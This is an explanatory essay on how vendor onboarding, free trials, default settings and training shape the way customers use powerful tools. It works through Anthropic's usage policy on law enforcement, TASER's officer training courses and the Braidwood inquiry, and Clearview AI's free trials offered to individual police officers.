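# How vendor training and onboarding shape the way customers use powerful AI tools

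## Written rules and the other ways customers learn what is allowed

Companies that sell powerful tools, such as police surveillance systems and general-purpose AI models, usually publish rules on what customers may do with them. Customers also pick up ideas of what is normal from sales representatives, free trials, default settings, training courses and support desks. These ideas often agree with the published rules. When they don't, it is unclear which has more influence on how people use the tool.

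The *vendor* makes or sells the tool. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a police department or a security firm, and its staff are the *users*. An *acceptable-use policy* is the vendor's written rules on what customers may and may not do with the product, usually as part of the contract. Someone who never uses the product may accept that contract without the daily users ever seeing it.

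### How a written rule binds a customer

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars customers from using its products to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes". This includes decisions to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence someone. Police and courts may still use the models for legal research. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

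Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporates this policy by reference, so customers who accept the terms also accept the policy without signing it separately. The terms take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes earlier. The customer is then responsible for all activity under its account, so an officer who has never heard of the rule can put a whole department in breach of it.

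Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company also runs *classifiers*, automatic filters that detect and block certain requests or outputs. Anthropic says that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke the policy. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Suspension requires only a reasonable belief that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. To terminate for a material breach, Anthropic must describe the breach and give the customer 30 days to fix it. But it may also end the contract on 30 days' notice without needing a reason.

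Vendors do use these powers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. But cutting off an anonymous individual is a very different decision from cutting off a paying police department, so we can't infer much from the total about how vendors would treat the department.

Monitoring can also miss violations of rules about *purposes*, because these rules depend on what the user does with the answer, and the vendor may see only what the user typed. Sometimes the vendor sees even less. In its terms for customers who reached its models through Google's Vertex cloud service, Anthropic (2024) stated that the data it received for checking compliance left out the customers' content; its example of what it did receive was the volume of use. The volume of use doesn't show whether a detective asked for legal research or for the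 name of a suspect. An *audit log*, a stored record of who used the tool, when and for what stated reason, can supply some of the missing information if the product keeps one and somebody reads it.

The public policy also doesn't always contain the rule that applies. AI companies run *access programs*, which give vetted customers models, or less restricted versions of models, that the public cannot use. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in its contracts with some government customers.

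### From sales pitch to renewal

*Onboarding* covers everything a vendor does to get a new customer using the product, including account set-up, welcome emails, training and first configuration. The customer's education starts earlier, with the sale. In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017), the law professor Elizabeth Joh collected some of the best-documented examples from policing. She describes how representatives of Taser, the stun-gun maker now called Axon, emailed police officials in Richmond, Virginia, about body cameras. One representative had read the state's procurement guide and pointed out an exemption from competitive bidding. In December 2015 the department signed a no-bid contract worth $2.4 million.

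Those emails offered Richmond a way around a stage at which officials might have compared products and asked what each one permitted, though they didn't teach the city how to use a camera. The problem extends beyond body cameras. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* lists open questions for local governments, including how to oversee AI proposals that may bypass the conventional solicitation process. A sales pitch can also affect whether customers take the rules seriously. A salesperson who demonstrates a banned use tells the customer that the ban isn't serious. Declining to demonstrate it does more to support the policy than a link at the bottom of a web page.

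In April 2017 Taser offered every police department in the country a free one-year trial of its cameras, with software, storage, training and technical support. Departments could then return the cameras or buy them, but by that point their officers would have had a year to form habits. Joh notes that many departments were adopting cameras with few guidelines on when to record or how long to keep the video. A vendor could instead refuse to open an account until the department has named a responsible official and adopted its own policy, though this would mean fewer trials.

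During set-up the customer encounters the *default settings*, the configuration a product has unless somebody changes it. Small choices in these settings can matter a great deal. Joh gives the example of the police shooting of Keith Scott in Charlotte, North Carolina, in September 2016. The department's written policy required uniformed officers to switch on their cameras before any investigative contact, but the one uniformed officer at the scene broke this rule and switched his on about 45 seconds after arriving. His camera was designed with a buffer that preserves footage from just before the officer presses record, and it saved thirty seconds of video without sound. That design determined how much evidence survived from before he pressed record, and investigators could not tell from the silent footage what, if anything, the officers had said to Scott.

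Training gives users examples of what a general rule covers. Take the ban on using a model to "suggest decisions" in law enforcement. It clearly covers asking the model which of three people to investigate first. A request to summarise a witness statement is less clear-cut, and most users will adopt the instructor's view. If the instructor uses the question about the three people as a practice exercise, officers will learn that they can use the model in a way their employer agreed to avoid. Support staff have a similar influence over single cases, because users call them to ask how to finish a particular job. They also hear about real uses, so they have a better chance than most of their colleagues of catching a forbidden one.

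Finally, the contract comes up for renewal. Many vendors employ *customer success staff*, whose job is to increase a customer's use of the product and secure the next contract. They see an account that few people log into as a problem to solve. Renewal would also be a good time to ask for the audit log and review it with the customer, but staff whose targets are use and renewals have little reason to suggest that.

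### Why vendors want more use, and why they sometimes want less

Joh reports that police in Birmingham, Alabama, bought cameras in 2015 for about $180,000, only a fifth of the $889,000 five-year contract, which also covered data storage and management. Storage fees recur, and they depend on officers continuing to record.

The same logic now applies to a much larger business. Axon's software and services subscriptions were worth about $1.75 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, up 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026). Investors also watch net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier. Axon (2026) reported 125% for the first quarter, meaning those customers were paying 25% more, and credited their adoption of its newer software. Buying more products is not quite the same as running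 more searches per officer, but a department seldom pays for a second product when nobody uses the first. The link between use and revenue can be even tighter with AI models, because business customers often pay for each unit of text they process.

Police vendors also have a commercial interest in arrests and convictions. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point out that a vendor can advertise these results but gains no marketing advantage when crime is low or people go free. They oppose mass surveillance, and much of their paper concerns potential abuses, but this point depends only on the assumption that companies advertise what sells.

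Vendors also have reasons for restraint. Misuse can lead to lawsuits, and courts and regulators may hold a vendor to what its salespeople promised. Vendors can pass some of this risk to customers. For example, a customer that breaks Anthropic's policy must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over the misuse and pay any judgment. But an indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay, and it doesn't protect the vendor's reputation.

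Governments can also block a product. In 2013 Seattle barred city departments from installing surveillance equipment until the city council had issued guidance on its use, and Santa Clara County in California passed a similar ordinance in 2016. Even without such a law, a company can lose a contract because of public anger. In May 2025 Denver's city council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension for Flock Safety's licence plate cameras after weeks of protest over data sharing with federal immigration enforcement. Yet the mayor's office kept the cameras running during a "task force" review, as Beryl Lipton recounted in Techdirt, so the damage to Flock's reputation hurt the company less than the vote suggested.

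The timing of these incentives probably matters as much as their size. Vendors earn revenue from heavy use on a regular schedule, but misuse hurts them only later, and only if someone outside finds out.

### Rules on paper and rules in the product

An organisation can keep a rule for years while its daily work ignores it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this can be a stable arrangement. Organisations adopt many of their formal policies and procedures because courts, funders and the public expect them, and having them brings legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. But these rules are too general to fit every case, so following them closely would often get in the way. Organisations handle this by *decoupling*, which means keeping the rule, leaving the work to the people who do it, and avoiding the kind of inspection that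 would show how much the two differ. They rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everybody assumes that everybody else is doing the job properly. Meyer and Rowan observe that outsiders, such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, also tend to accept credentials at face value.

An acceptable-use policy could work like this. The vendor can point to the policy, the deployer can point to having accepted it, and neither gains much from checking whether it is followed. This stretches the theory, since Meyer and Rowan had schools and hospitals in mind more than sellers and buyers, and they offered propositions for others to test. They also denied that the good faith was fraudulent. Still, they argued that customers gain rights of inspection and control where outsiders can easily evaluate an organisation's output. This suggests that a rule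 should hold better where somebody can easily check compliance and has a reason to. Policing looks unpromising by that standard, because establishing whether a given search was proper takes far more work than counting arrests.

Joh argues that when written rules don't steer the work, the product often does. When one company dominates a market and lawmakers are slow to act, its design choices become "the de facto policies for the police". A department that is only considering secret recording may start doing it because its cameras come with a stealth mode. In a 2015 survey of seventy large police agencies, a common complaint was that the choice of vendor was driving technology decisions that should have been based on stated technical requirements.

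Joh makes a parallel argument about contracts, using stingrays, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones. In 2010, Tucson, Arizona, promised the manufacturer, Harris Corporation, not to disclose anything about the devices without its written consent. Baltimore's police went further in 2011 and agreed to seek dismissal of a criminal case, if asked, rather than reveal information about the devices. Joh lays most of the blame on Harris. But Baltimore's agreement was with the FBI, which could make that request, so the vendor's influence is hard to separate from the government's here. Joh's camera examples isolate it better, though even there police had some choice, since New York's department, the largest in the country, picked a smaller competitor.

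Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, extend the argument to machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions. Someone has to decide how to balance false alarms against misses, and what confidence level a result needs before the system reports it. These are policy decisions, and an agency that buys a finished system usually gets those decisions with it. Wisconsin courts used a program called COMPAS to help judge the risk that defendants would reoffend. When a defendant named Loomis challenged it, in a case that reached the state's supreme court, the courts could not establish how the program took gender into account.

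Mulligan and Bamberger trace this to a "procurement mindset". Purchasing law focuses on price and fair competition, and generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract, so nothing in the process requires anyone to ask what the settings should be. They rely on a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how to measure its success. They may have discussed these things without recording them, but it is hard to see how an agency could supervise a system without such records.

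Subscriptions let vendors keep some control over their products after the sale. Stanley and Yu note that a company selling through the cloud can disable a camera when the customer stops paying, and that Flock has been able to keep IPVM, a security research firm, from testing its products. They treat this control as a danger, but it also means that a vendor could switch off a tool that a customer was misusing, which a maker of handcuffs could not do. A vendor that sells subscriptions is therefore less convincing when it says it can't stop misuse.

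### Four questions, and how the cases came to light

The six cases that follow concern stun guns, two face recognition products, doorbell cameras, licence plate readers and software that drafts police reports. Each case has to answer the same questions:

1. What did the written rule permit and forbid?
2. What did the vendor's staff and materials teach?
3. What did the product allow?
4. What did users do?

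The answers are only as reliable as the documents behind them, which are not a random sample. Most of the cases became public because a journalist, a civil liberties group or a resident suspected something and filed a public records request. The stingray agreements emerged this way, as did a recent case in Dunwoody, Georgia, that Stanley and Yu describe. Flock promises customers that its employees see their data only in tightly controlled circumstances, but documents that a resident obtained indicated that employees were regularly watching live video from the company's cameras, including those at a Jewish community centre's pool and gymnastics area.

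People rarely file requests about a department where the training was sound and the officers followed it, so the cases overrepresent failures and don't show how often vendors' staff contradict the vendors' own rules. They are better evidence of how a contradiction comes about, because an email or a training slide shows what someone told a customer.

Some failures will be missing too. An effective secrecy clause keeps them hidden, and public records laws apply to the police but not to the companies that sell to them or to private deployers. If a vendor's trainer taught a security firm's staff bad habits, the slides would be on the two companies' servers, and an outsider would probably need a lawsuit or a leak to see them.

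## TASER: a manufacturer's course takes the place of public policy

TASER International, now called Axon, sold police both a stun gun and the course that taught officers to use it. The gun fires two barbed darts on wires, and the current between them locks up a person's muscles for five seconds at a time. An officer can also press the front of the gun against someone's skin, which hurts intensely but doesn't incapacitate. By 2005, more than 7,000 of the 18,000 US law enforcement agencies used the weapon, according to company figures in *Use of Tasers by Selected Law Enforcement Agencies*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Each of those agencies had to decide how much resistance justifies a shock. Many never wrote a detailed answer, so their officers learned one from the manufacturer's slides.

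### A course that instructors may not change

The company trains police officers as master instructors, who train instructors inside each department, who train the officers on the street. The October 2007 version of the course had 265 slides and a DVD of video clips, many of real incidents. Braidwood (2009) describes this training in *Restoring Public Confidence*, the report of a public inquiry in British Columbia.

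The company controls its classes quite tightly. Under Axon's *In-House Instructor Course* (2018), instructors must check the company's website within 72 hours of teaching a class and use only the current materials. They must use the slides, videos and notes in full and are "NOT authorized to make any changes". The course also states that Axon's training "does NOT set use of force policies" and that each agency is responsible for writing its own. Officers see the same two statements in Axon's *TASER X26P Conducted Energy Weapon (CEW)* (2019), a course for ordinary users.

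TASER International's *User Certification Course TASER X26 Electronic Control Device* (2010) required every student to sign a liability release before the class began. By 2018, only students who volunteered to be shocked had to sign one, though all students still had to acknowledge that they had read the warnings.

Each of these terms makes sense on its own. The ban on changes stops a local instructor from deleting a warning he finds tiresome. A company in Arizona is in no position to decide what a city in another state should accept as reasonable force.

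The terms have a different effect in a department with little policy of its own. When the instructor reaches the slide about agency policy, he has little to add, and he is not allowed to cut a safety claim he doubts. Axon does encourage instructors to discuss the good and bad points of each video in light of the department's policies, but they can do so only if the department has them. The officers leave with a certificate and examples that all came from the manufacturer. If one of them later misuses the weapon, the company can point to the slide where it said it does not set policy.

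Such departments were common. *Stun Gun Fallacy* (Schlosberg, 2005) surveyed 79 agencies in northern and central California for the local ACLU and found that 56 had Tasers. Only four had produced any training materials of their own, though the paper's table lists another ten as "not stated", so the true number may be higher. Only four limited how many times an officer could shock the same person.

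### What officers learned about when to fire

The company told agencies to write a use-of-force policy and cover it in class. It also warned officers not to rely too much on the weapon and to avoid using it on pregnant or frail people when possible. But its materials also gave a lot of guidance on when to fire.

In version 12 of the course, current in 2005, the company taught officers to "ALWAYS be prepared to use more than one cycle", meaning more than one five-second shock. They were to use as many cycles as they needed to make the person comply or to let colleagues restrain him. Schlosberg also describes a model example in which armed police surround a naked, unarmed man lying on the ground and shock him to make him roll over.

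The 2007 version supported shocking people in a state of "excited delirium", a disputed label for extreme agitation, and advised officers to consider having an ambulance standing by. The mental health specialists who spoke to Braidwood all recommended calming such people down. They regarded a shock or physical restraint as about the worst response.

The course also taught officers that the weapon was safe. Version 11, from January 2004, included the line "No reports of TASER weapons causing death". By then 39 people in the United States and Canada had died in incidents involving a Taser. Many had taken drugs or been in a long struggle, so the shock didn't necessarily kill them, but the slide gave officers no reason to think it might have.

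The weapon itself did little to limit how often or how long officers could shock someone. One pull of the trigger gives a five-second shock, and on the X26, the standard model for years, the current continues for as long as the officer holds the trigger down. One battery could power up to 195 five-second shocks. For the later X26P, the company offered a time limit only through an optional battery pack, which sounds an alert after about three seconds and ends the shock at five even if the officer keeps holding the trigger.

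In September 2004 an officer in Vallejo, California, shocked 21-year-old Andrew Washington with a Taser 17 times in three minutes as Washington tried to climb a fence. Washington died, and the medical examiner later admitted that he hadn't known enough about Tasers to say whether the weapon had played a part. His only material on the subject had been a manual from the manufacturer.

### Serving officers on the company's payroll

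Police officers may trust a colleague more than a salesman, and TASER International openly credited much of its growth to using serving officers as trainers. According to Defalco's Associated Press story, *TASER Gave Stock Options To Active-duty Cops Moonlighting As Master Trainers*, the company had about 300 master instructors and paid around 35 of them by the session. It also gave stock options to four active-duty officers who sat on the board overseeing its training.

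One of the four was Jim Halsted, a police sergeant in Chandler, Arizona. In March 2003, with the company's president watching, he urged the city council to equip every patrol officer with a Taser. "No deaths are attributed to the M26 at all," he said, referring to the model of the time. That day the council approved the purchase of 300 more Tasers and related equipment for $193,000. Halsted held options on 750 shares in the company. After later stock splits, they were worth about $300,000 at their peak. The company had also given him a trip to Hawaii for training more instructors in 2001 than anyone else. He later left the police to become one of the company's regional sales managers.

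A city inquiry found that Halsted had broken no conflict-of-interest law. He said he had told the council he was a paid trainer, and he maintained that the amount was irrelevant. The company's spokesman called the use of off-duty officers as trainers "standard industry practice" and said police may take outside work if they follow their department's disclosure rules. The spokesman also said that board members had received no options since 2003.

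The company's reply is a better defense of the session fees than of the stock options. A trainer on a fee earns the same whether or not his department buys anything, but options tie his savings to the company's sales. Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, told reporters that it considered such payments "somewhat of a conflict of interest" and didn't make them. It's hard to say how much the money affected the teaching, since paid and unpaid instructors used the same slides. The connection to purchasing is clearer. In Minneapolis, the officer who served as the department's point man on Tasers was also one of the company's master instructors.

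### The Braidwood inquiry

On 14 October 2007, four officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices most of British Columbia, approached a Polish immigrant named Robert Dziekanski at Vancouver's airport. A video shows him facing them with his hands by his sides. They shocked him several times with a TASER, and he died within minutes.

The provincial government appointed Thomas Braidwood, a judge, to run two inquiries, one into the death and one into how the province's police used the weapon in general. The general inquiry reported first, in June 2009. Braidwood held 15 days of public forums, at which 61 people spoke. His researchers collected every agency's policies and training materials and coded the incident reports from December 1998 to the end of 2007.

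City police had reported 1,397 uses, a count that includes threatening someone with the weapon or just drawing it. The real number may have been up to twice as high. The researchers looked for police reports matching 32 public complaints about Tasers and couldn't find reports for 18 of the complaints.

Ten agencies, about two-thirds of those in the province, trained their officers only from the manufacturer's materials, and five of the ten used outdated versions. The provincial police academy had taught the course to all city recruits, also from the company's materials, but stopped in 2006 after Vancouver's department decided to hand-pick the officers who would carry the weapon. Even the smallest departments then had to organise their own training, and the basic course came to range from four to sixteen hours.

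The province had no rule on when police could use the weapon. Each force wrote its own, and an official with no criteria to apply had to approve it. Most forces allowed officers to shock someone for "active resistance", which included pulling away from an officer or walking off. Most of their training materials didn't define the term. A Vancouver constable told the inquiry that it made no difference whether the suspect had broken a liquor law or committed murder. His deputy chief said he would be "horrified" if an officer shocked a jaywalker for walking away. In more than 160 of the reported cases, officers drew or fired the weapon when the person was cooperating or resisting only passively, which didn't meet even the existing threshold.

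Braidwood proposed that training cover *how* to use the weapon, that policy cover *when* to use it, and that the provincial government write the policy. He had no objection to the manufacturer explaining how its product works, but he thought it inappropriate for police to rely on the company for policy or for answers to disputed medical questions. Ontario's association of police chiefs had made much the same distinction in October 2008.

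He blamed the province more than the company. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Report of Proceedings (Hansard)* (2012) records him telling a committee of legislators three years later that civilian authority had "abdicated" its responsibility. The attorney general who approved the weapon in 1999 had relied largely on a six-month trial in Victoria, in which officers used it 14 times. He testified that he had received assurances that police would use it sparingly, against people who were violent or threatening, but nobody turned those assurances into a provincial rule.

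Some people in policing preferred to leave the policy gap that the company filled. In 2005 the Canadian Police Research Centre, in a review that the country's police chiefs had requested, advised that it would be "unwise and counter-productive" to specify when officers could use the weapon. In the same review, the Centre complained that police had to rely completely on the manufacturer's claims about safety.

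### The RCMP's own review

A team led by John Kiedrowski completed an independent review for the RCMP in June 2008. According to Braidwood's summary, the reviewers criticised the force for adopting the weapon in 2001 without fully examining the research, and for relying too heavily on officers' anecdotes and information from the manufacturer. They found the same reliance in the force's policies and training, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Report criticises Canada's use of Tasers*. They wrote that police need "to be assiduous in assessing the manufacturer's information", but didn't fault the company for promoting its product. TASER International maintained that no one had conclusively linked its devices to any death in Canada.

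When the review came out, the RCMP replied that it had already restricted the weapon to incidents involving a threat to officers or the public and now required officers to recertify every year.

In 2012 Braidwood went further than he had in his report, telling the legislators that the manufacturer's materials had led officers to believe mistakenly that the Taser was always safe, and that Dziekanski's death "can in part be traced to that misunderstanding". Kiedrowski's findings lend this some support. But the RCMP also taught its officers its own model of when to use force, which bound all of them and allowed a shock for active resistance. The manufacturer's influence is easier to establish in the ten agencies that had no other course.

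### What happened after the province wrote a rule

Braidwood recommended that an officer use the weapon only if the person is causing bodily harm, or if the officer has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is about to. Even then, the officer must be satisfied that neither lesser force nor calming the person down would work. He wanted officers to stop after one five-second shock and reassess. He rejected the threshold of "assaultive behaviour", which several earlier reviews had suggested, because it would cover even an attempted common assault. He still concluded that society was better off with the weapon than without it.

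The province accepted all his recommendations on the day he released the report. In 2012 it adopted binding standards, with a threshold worded almost the same as his. Police in British Columbia had already cut back by then, firing the weapon 87% less often in 2011 than in 2007. Vancouver officers fired it 47 times from 2010 to 2014, compared with 93 times in 2006 alone, according to Vancouver Is Awesome's *VPD sees dramatic drop in Taser use*.

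These drops are large, but it is hard to credit the standards for them because most of the decline came earlier. The RCMP had tightened its policy by late 2008. Around the same time, the province's other agencies agreed to pull their older weapons for testing, because a broadcaster's tests had found that four of 44 weapons delivered far more current than the manufacturer specified. The airport video had probably made officers warier too. Braidwood warned that the 87% figure left questions open, such as whether more officers had been injured, although he understood that officers weren't using their guns more.

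The province also took over part of the teaching by producing its own training module, partly online. It decided against sending every officer to the police academy, apparently because of the cost. When it later accepted a newer Taser model, a panel recommended conditions to ensure that agencies aligned their training and procedures with the provincial standards, according to CTV News' *New, improved Taser is accepted for police use in B.C., province says*. Training now had to follow policy, as Braidwood had wanted.

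Use has since risen again slightly. The Government of British Columbia's *BC Police Intermediate Weapon Use, 2024* gives a rate of 1.01 uses per 1,000 police reports in 2024, up from 0.84 in 2020. The RCMP had greatly increased its stock of the weapons in 2023 and was certifying more officers, which may explain some of the rise. Less reassuringly, 28% of discharges in 2024 involved pressing the weapon against the body, a technique that works mainly through pain. That was twice the share in 2020.

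### Did the manufacturer spread caution faster?

There is a case for leaving the training to the company. Few small-town police chiefs follow cardiology research, whereas a manufacturer hears about accidents from all its customers and can warn thousands of departments at once.

The police in DeKalb County, Georgia, bought 125 Tasers in 2004, and their chief was enthusiastic about them. In August 2005, he and the county's chief executive shelved the weapons. The police chief had been reading the research, but said he made up his mind when TASER International stated in a bulletin that repeated shocks could impair breathing.

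The advice on where to aim is a more important example. In 2007 the company still listed the upper chest among the primary targets for an officer pressing the weapon against someone's body. It already preferred the back for darts, but because clothing is tighter and muscles are stronger there, not to protect the heart. Braidwood concluded in June 2009 that the risk of a fatal heart rhythm was greatest when the darts landed on either side of the heart. The company began advising officers to avoid the chest that year, and by May 2010 the advice was in the user course. TASER International's stated reasons on the slide were to lower the risk to the heart and to avoid "the controversy" over whether that risk existed. The ban on changes helped here, because a sceptical instructor couldn't remove the slide.

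How fast such advice reached officers depended on whether departments used the current version of the course, and in the 2000s many didn't. Of the 56 California departments with Tasers, Schlosberg could confirm only 13 that used the latest version, and two were still using one from 2002. Half of the ten agencies in British Columbia that relied on the company's course were also using outdated versions. If departments took up the chest advice at that pace, some officers would have kept aiming at the chest for years. By 2018 the company required annual recertification for users as well as the 72-hour check for instructors. Together, these requirements should get a new warning to every certified officer within about a year, as long as departments comply.

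The warnings also conflicted. The company warned about breathing in a 2005 bulletin, but stated in its 2007 slides that shocks across the chest do not impair normal breathing. Braidwood found the same disagreement in what agencies across British Columbia taught. Six taught that long or repeated shocks had no adverse effect on the heart or breathing, while five taught that long shocks might impair breathing.

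Some police were more cautious than the company. The chief in Newark, California, declined to buy Tasers because he couldn't rule out a death in a situation that didn't justify lethal force. Seven agencies in British Columbia prohibited shocking trainees, a practice the company had strongly recommended in 2004. One had raised its threshold for using the weapon to combative behaviour before Braidwood reported.

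Courts also pushed the company towards caution. In 2005 it had taught officers to use as many cycles as they needed to gain compliance. In its 2010 course it drew on *Beaver v. City of Federal Way* to teach that a suspect's failure to obey a command cannot by itself justify repeated shocks. The new advice appeared next to slides on how to avoid liability for excessive force. The change was an improvement for departments with no policy of their own, but again no public body had chosen the rule.

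*A Force to be Reckoned With* (Whitfield and Lai, 2011) surveyed police agencies in Arizona, the company's home state, and found that despite the standard course, officers were still getting inconsistent guidance on when it was appropriate to use the weapon.

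## Clearview AI: free trials sent to individual officers

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face recognition to police, offered its app directly to officers, whereas TASER International's course reached them through their departments. A user uploads a photo of someone, and the app searches for the same face among billions of photos the company has copied from social media and other public websites. In 2019 and early 2020, almost any officer with a work email address could get a free account, and many police chiefs did not know that their staff had them.

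### The rules and the emails

Clearview AI's *Terms of Service* (2020), in force from 17 January 2020, limited use of the app to law enforcement or security work that the user's employer had authorised. This rule came from a code of conduct in the app's Settings menu. Users also had to verify every match independently and could not show outsiders the company's marketing materials or emails without its consent.

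In a blog post on 23 January, Clearview wrote that its technology came with "strict guidelines and safeguards". Four days later it added that police needed a supervisor's permission to create an account. BuzzFeed News reporters Haskins and Mac compared these statements with emails Clearview had sent to police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, the previous autumn. The company had encouraged officers there to invite as many colleagues as they wanted and to try the app on friends and family.

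Clearview kept sending the same emails after the new terms took effect, so any tightening of its rules between the autumn and January does not explain the contrast. One detective's messages, including Clearview AI's *Can you get to 100 searches with Clearview?* (2020), show how the sequence worked.

In July 2019 the detective received an advertisement for the free trial through CrimeDex, an alert service for investigators. CrimeDex's staff noted that they didn't normally send out vendors' advertisements as alerts, but were making an exception because the app had helped them solve so many cases. Six days later Clearview sent him an invitation, in which the only rule was that his password must have eight characters and include a number. About a minute after that, he received three tips:

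- He should search a lot and try to reach 100 searches, perhaps with a selfie or a celebrity among them.
- He should send in the names of colleagues who might want an account.
- If he liked the app by the end of the trial, he should put the company in touch with whoever handled purchasing.

In a disclaimer at the bottom, Clearview warned that results were "indicative and not definitive" and that officers must do further research. The company didn't mention getting a supervisor's approval.

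On 21 January 2020, four days after the new terms took effect, Clearview suggested that the detective take a selfie with the app, then try his friends, his family or "a celebrity like Joe Montana or George Clooney". It told him to "feel free to run wild with your searches". On 23 January, the day of the blog post about safeguards, it again urged him to reach 100 searches, claiming that investigators who did so had "the best chances of successfully solving crimes". That same week, someone at the Norfolk sheriff's office in Massachusetts received Clearview AI's *Refer your colleagues to Clearview* (2020), which included the words "No limits" and instructions for getting other officers a free account immediately.

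An officer can reasonably test the app with a selfie, because he knows who is in the photo and can tell whether the results are right. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, told BuzzFeed News that he had searched for two people he knew and decided that the app didn't work as advertised. Searches for friends and celebrities are harder to defend, because those people may not have agreed to them. Clearview told Congress in June 2020 that potential investors could search only for themselves or for people who had consented, but it set no such condition in its emails to police.

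The advice to reach 100 searches is weaker. Clearview gave no figures to support it, and the comparison could mislead even if it were true. Someone who runs more searches will usually get more matches, even if each search is no more likely to succeed. Detectives with plenty of clear photos will probably also search more and solve more. Each extra search also brings another chance of a false match, and police have jailed people after false matches from other companies' tools. Clearview was inconsistent about this risk. Its *Clearview FAQ*, a guide for trial users, told officers that they would "almost never get a false positive", and a page later said that the company made no guarantees about accuracy.

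### How a free trial gets around the department

When a department buys software, someone has to approve the spending, lawyers can read the contract, and managers can decide who may use the product and for what. A free trial involves no spending, so it may bypass these checks. The officer accepts the terms himself and can start searching within minutes. BuzzFeed News compared the strategy to that of office software companies such as Slack and Dropbox, which win over employees first and count on them to persuade the employer to pay. By the time Clearview's salespeople reached the purchasing manager, several officers might already rely on the app.

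The trial gave users 30 days of unlimited searches from their first login. But Clearview AI told them it would "not automatically shut off your account" afterwards, and that they could ask for more time. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer's trial lasted from November 2019 to November 2020, and he ran nearly 800 searches. The police department had at first denied that anyone there used the app.

Clearview's software kept an audit log, but an officer's searches could go unseen by anyone else. The log stored searches forever by default, and an organisation's administrator could review them and remove users. When an officer signed up alone, though, his department often had no administrator and no reason to appoint one. Clearview told users that its support staff could not see the photos they uploaded, and its lawyer later wrote that the company looked at search histories only if the client asked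 or if it needed to enforce its terms.

Seattle's city council has to approve the surveillance technology that the city's police use, and Clearview wasn't on the approved list. A burglary detective still opened an account in 2019 with his work email, according to Biometric Update's *Seattle police officer's use of Clearview AI face biometrics*. The ordinance covered the department but didn't address use by individual officers. The city's police oversight office said that opening an account might not break any policy. Investigators might need records held only by Clearview to find out whether the detective had used it for police work.

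### What the leaked figures count

According to internal Clearview data that a source gave BuzzFeed News, staff at 1,803 publicly funded US agencies ran almost 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020. BuzzFeed News estimated that more than 7,000 people ran them, an average of fewer than 50 each, well short of Clearview's target of 100. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021) added nearly 14,000 searches by 88 agencies in 24 other countries. An earlier BuzzFeed News story gave a total of nearly 500,000 searches, but that figure included private companies such as Macy's and Walmart.

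These numbers are a better measure of how widely the app spread than of how many investigations it affected. An agency needed only one search to be listed, and the count includes demonstrations at trade shows and officers looking up a colleague as a test. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* explains that reporters also found misspelled names and agencies placed in the wrong state, which they corrected where they could. When the reporters asked in March 2021, Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the data was authentic, though its lawyer had said of the earlier story that the information contained "numerous inaccuracies".

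The reporters contacted all 1,803 US agencies. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the app, 210 denied it and 1,159 didn't answer. Officials at 34 agencies had found staff using it without approval, and 69 agencies first denied any use and then discovered that they were wrong. Since most agencies never answered, the true numbers are probably higher.

In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for a tool like Clearview AI on their own. He then learned that a few had done so in 2019 and had used the app to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," he told the reporters. An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington state had signed up without permission and added the app to a course for police officers. The Guard removed it after the reporters asked about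 it.

Some officers kept using Clearview after a ban. Alameda, California, prohibited face recognition in December 2019, but according to the data, police there used Clearview until at least February 2020. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had been paying customers but stopped using the app because they couldn't get the company to comply fully with an audit. Officers then signed up for free trials.

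### New York and Victoria

The New York Police Department (NYPD) first used Clearview's app in an official trial from December 2018 to March 2019. Officers kept using the app long after the trial ended, according to emails described in *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit*, by the Southern Poverty Law Center's Hatewatch. In December 2019 a detective on a federal task force asked Clearview for a trial version and received an invitation two days later. The next month he referred three Immigration and Customs Enforcement employees to the company.

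By February 2020 more than 40 people at the NYPD had run over 11,000 searches, or roughly 270 each, the most of any organisation in the data. Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency* reports that many of the officers using Clearview were outside the department's specialist face recognition team, and that some had put the app on their personal phones, which the department forbade. The NYPD said its practices neither authorised nor specifically prohibited services like Clearview. It adopted a new face recognition policy in March 2020.

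Police in Victoria, Australia, received the same emails but used the app far less. iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool* reports that at least five officers, including two intelligence analysts, signed up in late 2019. Clearview told them to "search a lot", refer colleagues and aim for 100 searches. Several other officers ignored their invitations. According to the leaked data, the whole force ran just over ten searches.

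Victoria Police had denied that its officers used the app, and confirmed the use only when a member of the public obtained the emails through a freedom of information request. The force then said that a child exploitation team had tested the app on publicly available images, that no one had used it in an investigation, and that there was no formal agreement because the trial was free. Victoria Police already had its own face recognition system and later described Clearview as unsuitable.

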